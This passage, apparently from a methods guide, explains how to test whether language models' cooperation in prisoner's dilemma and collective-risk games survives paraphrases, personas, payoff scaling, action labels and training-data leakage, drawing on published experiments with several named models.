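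The table contains the same command, in a row labelled "Style". If the command alone caused the drop, the table should have caused one too. Gemini's results fit this explanation, since its cooperation fell by about 36 points with both formats. GPT-5.2's don't, because it cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose. For GPT-5.2, either the layout itself matters or the label "Style" weakens the command. Claude's results are somewhere in between.

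Two more versions would help separate these explanations. One would break the original prose into bullets without changing a word, and the other would keep the prose but add "Stay strategic and competitive" as its own sentence. Until someone runs them, the result shows that small edits can strongly change models' behavior, but not that bullets alone made GPT-5.2 defect.

### Moral language, risk and memory

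To test framing, Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and described the game in standard, moral or risk terms. The moral version presented the choice as one between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. It raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and DeepSeek's by 2.2, with no clear effect on the other two models.

The risk version called cooperating "safer" and defecting "riskier". In a single round, however, a defector gets 1 or 5 points and a cooperator gets 0 or 3, so defecting has the better worst case. Defecting does have the wider range of results and may provoke retaliation, so the description isn't plainly false. But it includes information about the merits of each action, which a neutral story would leave out.

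The results also suggest an effect of wording that the researchers didn't set out to test. If moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, its rate under the standard description was at most 80.7%. But in the persona test, with the same persona and the same standard names for the actions, it cooperated 98.2% of the time. This may be because the standard description in the framing test includes an instruction to maximise total points, while the basic prompt calls only for "a reasonable action". That instruction may have lowered cooperation by 17 points or more, about as much as the moral language raised it.

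In the memory test, players saw earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics that they could have worked out from the history. Only GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant effect. Gemini's largest difference was 13.8 points, against 6.2 for GPT-5.2, but its results varied so much that 30 runs were too few to establish whether the difference was real.

### How play between copies changes the effect

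A small change in one player's behaviour can grow when the other player reacts to it. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four scripted partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move. Let Δₒ be the change in the model's cooperation rate with partner *o* when the persona format changes. The average size of the effect with scripted partners is

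*S*(fixed) = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|) / 4.

If *S*(LLM) is the size of the effect when two copies play each other, then

*A* = *S*(LLM) − *S*(fixed).

Play between copies amplifies the effect when *A* is positive and dampens it when *A* is negative. The table gives all three quantities in percentage points.

| Model | Prose or list: scripted | Copies | *A* | Prose or table: scripted | Copies | *A* |
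|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 (could be zero) |

When copies of the same model played each other, the difference between prose and list grew in three models and shrank in DeepSeek. This isn't a fixed trait of each model, because the effect reversed for GPT-5.2 and Claude when prose was compared with a table instead of a list.

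A made-up example shows how amplification can happen. Suppose a model always cooperates in the first round. After that, it cooperates 98% of the time if its partner cooperated in the previous round and 5% of the time if its partner defected. A new format lowers the 98% to 80%. With a partner that always cooperates, the model's average cooperation rate over ten rounds falls from about 98% to 82%. With a copy of itself, it falls from about 92% to 50%, because each defection makes the other copy more likely to defect.

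Dampening can happen when the format affects only how a model treats defectors. Suppose a model always cooperates with a cooperative partner, but the new format makes it forgive half of all defections instead of none. With a partner that always defects, its cooperation rises from 10% to 55%. Two copies of the model would cooperate in every round under both formats, so self-play would show no effect.

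But part of the measured gap probably comes from the instructions. Models were told that the opponent followed a fixed policy when they played scripted partners, and that the other agent was another model with the same prompt framing when they played copies.

GPT-5.2's results with prose and table suggest that this mattered. The four differences average 58.9 points, so they add up to about 236. Even if the differences with the random partner and the constant defector were both 100 points, the maximum, those with tit-for-tat and the constant cooperator would still have to add up to about 36. Both of these partners cooperate with anyone who cooperates. GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copies at least 97% of the time in both formats, so it should have seen almost the same history with these partners as with its copies, and made almost the same choices. It didn't, so something other than the partner's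 moves must have changed its behaviour. Calling the partner "another player" in both conditions would remove the problem.

### Four models that barely moved and one that did

Huynh and colleagues tested two more conventional paraphrases in their collective-risk game, in which six players must pay a total of 120 units to avoid a possible loss. The first is slightly more conversational than the original, and the second reads like a legal notice, with "admissible sums" and holdings that are "forfeited in full". Both keep every rule and the two reminders that the target works out at 2 units per player per round.

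Each entry in the table is the average amount each player paid over a whole game, across 20 games, half at 10% risk and half at 90%. A repeat of the original prompt shows how much the averages move by chance.

| Model | Original | Repeat of original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
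| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 20.6 |

Four models changed by at most 1 unit, so not every model is sensitive to wording. Grok fell by 14.5 units under the second rewording, with a 95% interval from 12.3 to 16.5. The share of its players who paid the maximum in every round fell from 54% with the original wording to 26% with the first rewording and zero with the second.

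Rewording the prompt changed the order of only one of the ten pairs among the five models. Grok paid 14.2 units more than Claude with the original prompt and 0.3 units less with the second rewording. The second result is effectively a tie, but it shows that Grok's large lead depended on the wording. An experimenter could not have predicted this from the other four models, so each model needs its own test.

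Behaviour can also change while the average stays nearly the same. Under the original prompt, 97% of Qwen's players paid nothing in the last round. With the first rewording 57% did, and with the second 100% did, although Qwen's average payment differed by only 1.4 units between the two rewordings.

The same thing happened to GPT-5.6 Luna under a neutral framing, which replaced the "climate account" with a shared account and removed the statement that the group must reach the target. Luna's average fell by only half a unit, but its groups reached the target in 6 of 20 games instead of 15.

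Another version left out the two reminders about paying 2 units per round. Without them, Qwen's players paid 34.7 units on average instead of 18.4. At three risk levels, its groups reached the target in all 30 games, compared with none in the repeat of the original. They overpaid so much that each player's expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 units. The reminders look redundant because anyone can divide 120 by six players and ten rounds, so an editor could easily have cut them to tidy the prompt and called the result a paraphrase.

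### The same game among friends and in business

Researchers knew by 2024 that models differ in how much weight they give to the story and to the payoffs. An experiment that year put GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 through four games, each with several stories and 300 trials per combination. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated the cooperation rates from its published charts and compared a business meeting with a conversation between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, the results were:

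| Model | Business | Friends | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 0.05 |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 0.32 |

The last column applies their robustness score, 1 − *D*/log 2, to these two rates. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the shares of each action under the two stories, which measures how far, on average, the two sets of shares lie from their mean. The score is 1 if the model behaves identically in both stories and 0 if it always cooperates in one and always defects in the other. The paper's own summary scores are higher, partly because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank every effect by 30% to be cautious.

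A high robustness score isn't necessarily good. GPT-3.5 scores as the most robust of the three models because it mostly defected in both stories, and a model that ignored the game completely would score a perfect 1. The score needs to appear alongside a test of whether the model responds to the stakes.

It also addresses a different question from the original experiment, which concluded that GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the story and GPT-4 mainly to the structure of the game. GPT-3.5's behaviour changed little overall, and most of that change came from the story. GPT-4's behaviour varied much more between games than between most of the stories, but the story about friends reversed its choice in the prisoner's dilemma. A comparison should report both how much a model's behaviour changes and what causes the change.

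### Thousands of stories, perhaps not one game

A few hand-written stories may not include the ones that matter. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 stories for each combination of ten topics, a real or imaginary world, and three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then made a single choice in each story. The three models are now old, but the method is still useful.

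GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies and 44% with enemies, which is a sensible response to the relationship. Other shifts are harder to justify. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% when the story was set in the real world to 37% when it was set in an imaginary one. Averaged over all the stories, it cooperated 59% of the time in both worlds, so its cooperation must have risen in other imaginary-world stories, which hid this drop.

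The order of the models also depended on the topic. Llama was the most cooperative model in twenty-first-century politics (75%, against 74% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o) and the least cooperative in sport (26%, against 44% for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o). GPT-4o cooperated more than Claude in seven of the ten topics and less in three, although each of those three differences is small enough to be due to chance.

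It's doubtful whether all of these stories describe a prisoner's dilemma. Robinson and Burden told the story writer to leave out the payoff numbers, so that the models would respond to the situation rather than recite a familiar answer. In the example they print, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loans. If both choose strict terms, they get moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If only one chooses flexible terms, it gets a short-term boost in reputation or influence.

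The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that boost is worth more than the shared success, which the story doesn't specify. If it's worth less, a selfish player who expects the other to cooperate should cooperate too. Some of the variation between stories may therefore come from differences in the game. The example also casts the model as the Fund's managing director, so it changes the story and the persona together.

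### When the scoring creates the effect

Some sensitivity to wording may come from the software that reads the replies. Ye and colleagues asked for each decision in JSON, a structured data format, and counted a reply as a defection if the software still couldn't read it after one retry. A persona laid out as a list or table might lower a model's cooperation score just by leading it to answer in the wrong format.

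In a repeated game, such errors can spread. Suppose two players start by cooperating and always copy each other's last move. If the software wrongly records 8% of their moves as defections, their average cooperation rate over ten rounds falls from 100% to 65%. An error rate of about 30% would lower it to 23%, GPT-5.2's rate with the list. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to fail that often at naming one of two actions, so scoring errors probably don't explain most of its drop, though they could matter for the smaller effects.

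Unreadable replies can't explain Grok's drop in the collective-risk game, because Huynh and colleagues found none among 187,000 decisions. Only two replies lacked the required last line. Experimenters can check whether unreadable replies explain a difference between wordings by reporting them separately for each wording and recalculating the difference without the affected games.

### Build and check the set

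A good set has 10 to 20 paraphrases of one base prompt, because a smaller set can easily miss a wording that changes a model's behaviour. If one in ten reasonable wordings has this effect, a set of 2 paraphrases has a 19% chance of including at least one, a set of 10 has a 65% chance, and a set of 20 has an 88% chance.

The paraphrases should differ in sentence structure, vocabulary, formality and layout. Several people, or several models outside the comparison, should write them, because a model may follow prompts better when they are in its own style. Small edits to one sentence would make the set look large without testing much.

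Before any model plays, at least two people who didn't write the variants should read each one on its own and write down:

- the payoffs for every combination of actions
- the number of rounds, and whether the players know it
- the goal, if the prompt states one
- what the player knows about the partner and about earlier rounds
- every hint, example, reminder or judgement about an action

Their answers should match those for the base prompt, and the experimenter should repair or drop any variant that fails. The last item on the list would have caught the command to stay competitive, the "riskier" label and the missing reminders. The set of variants has to be final before the first run, because choosing variants after seeing the scores would let the experimenter tune the ranking.

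Every model should play every variant the same number of times, with the base prompt run twice to show how much results vary by chance. Framings and personas belong in separate sets, with results reported for each framing and each persona, because an average over framings depends on how many friendly and hostile stories the experimenter wrote. For personas, a useful design tests no persona, a selfish one and a cooperative one, each in two layouts, to separate the effect of content from that of format.

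The report should give each model's average over the paraphrases, its lowest and highest rates, and the standard deviation between wordings. Part of that standard deviation comes from chance. The part due to wording is roughly √(*s*² − *r*²/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation between the averages for each wording, *r* is the standard deviation between runs of the same wording, and *n* is the number of runs per wording. With *s* = 9 points, *r* = 20 points and *n* = 10, that is √(81 − 40), or about 6.4 points.

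For each pair of models, the report should also give the share of paraphrases in which the order reverses, though some reversals can occur by chance. Suppose model A cooperates 10 points more than model B under every wording, and runs vary by 20 points as before. With ten runs per wording, each measured difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so the order would reverse by chance in about 13% of wordings, or between one and two of 12. Three or four reversals out of 12 would be only weak evidence that the wording matters. Researchers should do a new set of runs for both models on any paraphrase that seems to reverse the order before treating it as an exception.

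## Change the numbers, labels and language without changing the game

An agent that bargains over $0.50 should behave the same way if the amount is written as 50 cents. Experimenters can check this with an invariance test, in which they change something that should make no difference to a player and see whether the choices stay the same. Paraphrases can't show whether the switch to cents matters, because they keep every number the same.

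People can disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing. For payoffs, there is a proof.

### Why multiplying the payoffs should have no effect

Let *u* be a player's payoff from an outcome, and replace every payoff with

*u*′ = *λu* + *c*,

where *λ* is any positive number and *c* is any number. If one action earns more on average than another before the change, it still does afterwards, because the change multiplies both averages by *λ* and adds *c* to both. Every best reply therefore remains a best reply, and every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. With *λ* = 10 and *c* = 0, the payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma become 50, 30, 10 and 0. Defecting still earns more whatever the partner does, and both players still do better if both cooperate.

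The prediction of no effect assumes that the player cares only about the stated payoffs and doesn't react to how the numbers look. Suppose a player feels guilty about defecting, and the guilt is as bad as losing 3 points. In the original game, defecting gains at most 2 points (5 instead of 3), so this player cooperates. Multiplying the payoffs by ten raises the gain to at least 10 points, so the same player defects. A change in behaviour is therefore not always a mistake, but this kind of guilt could only lower cooperation as the payoffs grow, not raise it.

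### Five models at ten scales

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma presented as a criminal interrogation. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both chose Option B and 6 if both chose Option A. If they chose differently, the player who chose A got no penalty and the other got 10. Option A is therefore defection and Option B is cooperation.

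The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten scale factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompt in five languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic) and told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Each of the five models played 200 games at each scale, for 10,000 games in total.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Gap in points |
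|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (scale 0.25) | 45.2% (scale 1) | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% (scale 100) | 49.4% (scale 0.1) | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (scale 1,000) | 87.2% (scale 0.25) | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (scale 0.01) | 68.0% (scale 5) | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (scale 0.01) | 91.0% (scale 2) | 63.6 |

Part of each gap is due to chance, because ten measured rates would vary somewhat even if the scale had no effect. Judging by the published margins of error, Claude's highest and lowest rates would then differ by roughly 5 points. When Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the scales among Claude's games, they very rarely got a gap as large as 8.1 points (p = 0.0025), so Claude's sensitivity is probably real but small.

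Grok's lowest rate is below every other model's lowest, and its highest rate is above every other model's highest. Its rank therefore depends on the scale:

| Scale | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gemini 79.2% | Qwen 47.6% | GPT 43.8% | Claude 40.7% | **Grok 27.4%** |
| 0.1 | Gemini 69.4% | GPT 54.0% | Qwen 49.4% | **Grok 44.0%** | Claude 37.9% |
| 0.25 | Gemini 87.2% | **Grok 81.5%** | GPT 64.4% | Qwen 45.5% | Claude 37.1% |
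| 2 | **Grok 91.0%** | Gemini 71.0% | GPT 63.7% | Claude 44.4% | Qwen 42.7% |
| 100 | Gemini 73.4% | GPT 66.3% | **Grok 65.4%** | Claude 40.7% | Qwen 39.9% |

Grok can rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five models depending on the scale, although its third place is effectively a tie for second. It would look the most cooperative in a test run only at scale 2 and the least cooperative in one run only at 0.01.

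Guilt or caution about high stakes can't explain this, because Grok mostly cooperates more as the penalties grow. Its cooperation rate also goes up and down, from 87.7% at scale 10 to 65.4% at 100 and 86.5% at 1,000. It dips similarly at scale 0.5, where the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5, the same four numbers as in the textbook version of the game. Those numbers may prompt a familiar answer, but that wouldn't explain the dip at 100.

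Even in the first round, before the players had any history to react to, Grok's cooperation varied by 76.2 points across the scales.

### An average that fits no model

Averaged over the five models, the cooperation rate is lowest at scale 0.01 (47.7%) and highest at 0.25 (63.1%). Most of this difference comes from Grok, whose rate rose by 54 points between those two scales, while Claude's and Qwen's fell slightly. Without Grok, the average varies by only about 6 points across all ten scales. The five-model average is therefore weak evidence that language models in general cooperate more when payoffs are larger than a few hundredths.

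The average also understates how sensitive the models are. Individual models vary by 24.9 points on average, but the average across models varies by only 15.4 because some rise where others fall. Running more games would make that average more precise, but it wouldn't make it an accurate description of any one model.

Even one model's average can be misleading. Qwen cooperated 43.5% of the time overall, but only 7.2% of the time with the cooperative persona and 79.8% of the time with the selfish one.

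### More cooperative when told to be selfish

Qwen's cooperation rate is lower with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, the opposite of what the personas should produce, and the same is true of the other four models at small scales. The table shows the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish persona, in percentage points. At the two smallest scales, no penalty is larger than 1.

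| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 (could be zero) |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

Only Claude and Gemini clearly reversed between small and large penalties. The pattern also didn't hold for a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cooperated far more with the cooperative persona at every scale. The researchers reported it separately because its developer had marked that version as a preview.

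Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story confused Qwen and Grok, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Some models may instead have read the penalties as rewards. If higher numbers were better, a player would earn more with Option B whatever the partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would do better if both chose A (6 each) than if both chose B (2 each). The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, with the two actions swapped. A selfish player who misread the penalties would choose B, which the researchers would count as cooperation.

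Neither explanation accounts for the difference between small and large penalties. A comprehension question, such as whether a result of 2 or 6 is better for the player, would help tell the two explanations apart. A model that misreads the penalties would answer incorrectly, while one that acts to help the police would still answer correctly. The researchers checked that their records gave each player the correct penalty, but not whether the models understood the game.

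The numbers can confuse people too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same numbers and three scales, describes 10 as the best payoff but counts Option A as defection. If 10 were the best payoff, Option B would be defection. Anyone who reuses a published game should work out from the payoffs which action is which.

### Number format and language

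Changing the scale also changes how the numbers are written. A penalty of 0.06 has a decimal point and 6,000 has more digits, so a model may split them into pieces differently. To separate format from size, Han and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the same penalties with two decimal places and with three. This changed its cooperation by about 1 point, while changing the scale from 0.1 to 1, with three decimals throughout, changed it by 9.6 points. An extra zero therefore doesn't explain Gemini's sensitivity to scale. Nobody ran this control on Grok, where the effect is largest, and it didn't cover other formats, such as numbers written as words.

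The language results have a more serious problem. All five versions of the prompt describe the numbers as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions tell the player to maximise its reward. The researchers kept this error so that their prompts would match an earlier published set. This is how often two of the models cooperated at the original payoffs, with 40 games per language:

| Language | GPT-5.4 Nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT's lead in points |
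|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 44% | +42 |
| Vietnamese | 50% | 26% | +24 |
| French | 55% | 37% | +18 |
| Arabic | 47% | 51% | −4 |
| Chinese | 49% | 69% | −20 |

GPT is ahead in the three languages whose prompts state the correct goal and behind in the two whose prompts state the wrong one. This doesn't prove that the wrong goal caused the reversal, but it means we can't attribute the reversal to language or culture. GPT's lead also varies in size among the three correct versions, so a ranking from English prompts may not hold in other languages.

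The error can't explain the scale effect, because the wording within each language stays the same at every scale. In English, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at scale 0.01 to almost 100% at scale 10.

### A test where scaling made no difference

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, got a different result. They told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and asked it to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Most models defected when the similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 did not qualitatively change the results for any of the five models in this part of the study.

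Kundu's and Han's results disagree less than they seem to. Kundu and colleagues only scaled payoffs up, and Han's models also changed little in that range, with cooperation rates moving by 0.6 to 6.8 points between scales 1 and 10. Kundu and colleagues couldn't have detected changes that small with ten samples per decision. The only model in both scaling tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the smallest gap of the five models in Han's experiment. Grok was not in Kundu's scaling test.

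The experiments also differed in how much the models could reason before choosing. Kundu and colleagues asked them to reason in writing first. In Han's experiment, each model produced about 80,000 tokens for 40,000 decisions, or about two per decision, so the models must have answered almost immediately. A model that compares the payoffs in writing may notice that multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

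Written reasoning is a plausible explanation, but Kundu's game also used points instead of penalties, lasted one round instead of ten, and had no personas. A follow-up could run Grok at scales 0.01, 1 and 10, with and without written reasoning, and with the payoffs stated as penalties or as points.

Leaving out the numbers does not fully avoid the problem. Han and colleagues propose a version that describes each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome" for a lone defector. But when Kundu and colleagues described outcomes by rank, the models filled in numbers of their own in their written reasoning, usually the standard ones.

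### The order of the stakes

Listing several payoffs in one prompt creates another problem, because the model may respond to their order. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025), in *Homo-silicus*, repeated an experiment in which Japanese students had cooperated less as the stakes rose. Each player had 100, 200 or 400 yen and could keep the money or give it to the other player, who would receive double. With 100 yen, both players ended with 200 if both gave and 100 if both kept.

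The researchers put all three stakes in one prompt, as separate games, and tested four orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. In all four orders, GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation rate fell from 75–85% in the first game to 20–30% in the third. The order had only a slight effect on the fourth model, DeepSeek-R1.

If the researchers had always listed the stakes from smallest to largest, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have seemed to cooperate less as the stakes rose, like the students, and with the opposite order it would have seemed to cooperate more. Perhaps the models treated the three games as three rounds of a single game, where it makes sense to defect in the last round.

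Using several orders helps only if they are balanced. Four orders can't put each of three stakes equally often in first, second and third place, because four isn't divisible by three. When Polachek and colleagues combined all the orders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini cooperated slightly more at higher stakes, but the researchers acknowledge that the mix of orders could have produced this. Three orders are enough if each stake appears once in each place. Presenting one game per conversation is simpler still. All four models are old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

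### Action labels and option order

In Han's experiment, Option A was always defection and Option B was always cooperation, so a model that prefers the letter B, or the option listed second, would look cooperative. Polachek and colleagues tried a second prompt that renamed the actions A and B. Cooperation fell slightly in three of the models, but the prompt changed other wording too. Neither study shows how much the labels matter.

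A clean test needs four versions, so that cooperation has each label and each position equally often. The rates in this example are invented.

| Cooperative action | Position in the list | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| B | second | 74% |
| B | first | 66% |
| A | second | 58% |
| A | first | 50% |

The model cooperates 62% of the time on average. The rate is 70% when cooperation is called B and 54% when it is called A, a difference of 16 points. Listing cooperation second instead of first raises the rate by 8 points, from 58% to 66%. An experimenter who ran only the first version would report 74%, which is 12 points too high. Different letter preferences alone could reverse the order of two models.

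The payoff table, worked examples and history of earlier rounds all have to use the new labels. The software that records the choices needs the same change, or it will count every cooperative move as a defection.

### A minimum set of checks

Most comparisons can manage the following:

- Run the game at three payoff scales, for example 0.01, 1 and 100. At least one scale should produce fractions, because that is where Han's models changed most.
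- Use all four combinations of label and position.
- State the payoffs both as penalties and as points. Subtracting each of Han's penalties from 10 gives the same game with 10 points for a lone defector, 8 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.
- Present one game per conversation, or balance the order.
- Test other languages only if the claim covers them. Someone who hasn't seen the original should translate each prompt back, so that a change in the goal comes to light.

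Combining the first three checks gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 conditions. With 15 games in each, a model plays 360 games, 120 of them at each scale. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 for 2,000 games per model, so 360 games would cost between about $0.70 and $12. Models that reason at length would cost more.

A model that always cooperates would pass all of these checks, so they need to go with changes that do alter the best move.

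### When a model fails

The experimenter should decide before the runs how large a change counts as a failure, for example 10 points. If a change exceeds that limit, the experimenter should first look for mistakes in the prompt, in the rule that defines which action is cooperative, and in the software that reads the replies, and then repeat the conditions that differed. When Han and colleagues repeated four of Gemini's scales, the rates moved by 0.2 to 3.8 points, so a 3-point difference between two scales would mean little. A comprehension check in each failing condition can then show whether the model misunderstood the numbers.

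If the failure persists, the model should stay in the comparison, but with its lowest and highest rates instead of a single score. Averaging over the scales doesn't solve the problem, because including more small scales would lower Grok's average.

Part of a ranking may still hold when the scale changes. At all ten of Han's scales, Gemini cooperated more than GPT, and GPT more than Claude, although some of the gaps were small. Gemini also cooperated more than Qwen at every scale. The report can state those comparisons without specifying a scale, but it needs to give the scale with Grok's rank.

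Someone choosing a model for a particular job can test it with the units and languages that the job involves. If the agent will see prices in dollars, its behaviour with dollars matters most. But if it behaves very differently with other units or languages, that is still a warning, because another team could later switch the system from dollars to cents without realising that this might change how the agent treats its partners.

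## Test whether the model already knows the game

Leakage is a model's exposure in training to the test, the game or published results about it. Leakage raises the score on an ordinary exam because the model has seen the answers, but a cooperation test has no answer key, so leakage can push the score either way. Textbooks explain that a selfish player should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that follows them will look selfish. Popular accounts praise tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, and a model that follows that advice will look cooperative.

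| What the model may have met in training | What it might do as a result |
|---|---|
| The game's name and textbook solution | Defect, even if the payoffs have changed |
| The standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) | Assume these numbers instead of reading the table |
| Advice such as tit-for-tat | Copy the partner, even where this is a bad strategy |
| Results of experiments with people | Contribute about half in a public goods game |
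| Transcripts or scores from the benchmark | Imitate the recorded play |

Some models may have had more exposure to a game in training than others, as Vallinder and Hughes warned about the donor game, so leakage can change how models rank. Newer models' training data may also include accounts of how older models played. For example, Raad Bin Tareaf released 8,220 game transcripts with *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Others can use the transcripts to check his results, but later models may also be trained on them.

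Knowing a game becomes a problem when a model follows what it remembers even though the game it is playing is different. Using that knowledge can also be reasonable. People learn about games too, and a model that uses tit-for-tat where it works well is playing sensibly.

### Ask the model what it recognises

The easiest check is to show the model the instructions in a separate conversation and ask whether it knows the game. But a "yes" proves little, as a dispute about a naming game shows. In this game, two players at a time each choose a name and score points if their choices match. Three researchers reported in 2025 that whole populations of language models settle on a shared name by playing it.

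Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating material about such games from their training data. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice.

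However, the question hints that a relevant theory exists, and a model can work out the best move from the payoffs. Correct answers therefore don't show that the model remembered anything about the experiment.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model can recognise a game and still respond to the prompt instead of the literature. All the models they asked answered as if they had a single partner. If agents had stuck to their first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would have struggled to agree. They concede that models are more likely to rely on the literature in other games. In informal tests in early 2024, most models attributed their choices in the ultimatum game to existing literature.

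Bin Tareaf also asked his models whether they recognised the games, and their answers predicted none of their behaviour. He tested only twelve models, so he could have missed a moderate correlation between recognition and behaviour. An experimenter who uses this check should also ask about a few invented games. If a model claims to recognise half of those, its claim to recognise the real one is weak evidence that it knows the game.

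### Ask the model to complete the text

Asking a model to complete a published script tests its memory better than asking it for a good move, because it can work out a good move from the rules but not the script's exact wording.

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of six video games, includes this check for Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama whose script fans have posted online. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then measured how similar the results were to the real script. The version of the first case written by OpenAI's o3 scored 0.86 against the real one but only 0.61 against the second case, so o3 had probably remembered the first case and not just the game's style.

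The correlation between similarity to the script and success in the game was 0.77. This suggests that memory helped, but more capable models may both remember more and reason better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the third-highest similarity and scored 6 points, while o1 had the fourth-highest and scored 26, more than any other model.

The researchers then replaced the names of characters and items, reworded the story, told the models to forget what they knew and required a reason for each action. In a group of six models, the correlation between similarity and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the correlation may be as strong as before, and the paper's conclusion that it "disappears" is too strong.

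The same caution applies to their check on Super Mario Bros. They shuffled ten images from the first level and asked six models to put them in order. The best model was 31% accurate, compared with 9% for random ordering. Models that did better also tended to rank higher in the benchmark, but with six models the correlation of about 0.7 was not statistically significant. The researchers call this kind of leakage negligible, although their data can't rule out a strong effect.

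Neither game tests cooperation, but the same method can be used with games that do. An experimenter can give a model the first half of a published prompt or transcript and ask it to continue, then do the same with an unpublished text in the same style. If the model's continuation matches the original much more closely for the published text, that suggests the benchmark was in its training data. Nearly every model has learned the prisoner's dilemma, so completing the standard payoffs would not be evidence that it was trained on the benchmark.

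### Change the payoffs under a familiar story

A disguised version of the game keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the names of the actions. If the model plays the disguised version differently, it may have been repeating a remembered answer to the familiar one, or it may just be sensitive to wording. If it plays the same way, it may be following the payoffs, or it may have recognized the game anyway. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguises can hide a game's general structure.

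Changing the payoffs is more informative because memory and the payoffs can then point to different actions. Suppose the experimenter keeps the story of the prisoner's dilemma but uses these points for the player:

| | Standard: partner cooperates | Standard: partner defects | Altered: partner cooperates | Altered: partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

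In the altered game, cooperating earns one more point whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2, or 2 instead of 1), and it also benefits the partner. A model that defects may be recalling the famous game, or it may have failed to read the table.

A comprehension check helps distinguish these explanations. In a separate conversation, the experimenter shows the model the same prompt and asks how many points it would get in each of the four cases and which action earns more.

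| Answers about the altered game | Likely reason for defecting |
|---|---|
| 5 points for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited | The model replaced the table with the standard payoffs |
| Other wrong numbers | It misread the table |
| All correct | It can read the table but didn't act on it, perhaps because it followed a remembered rule |

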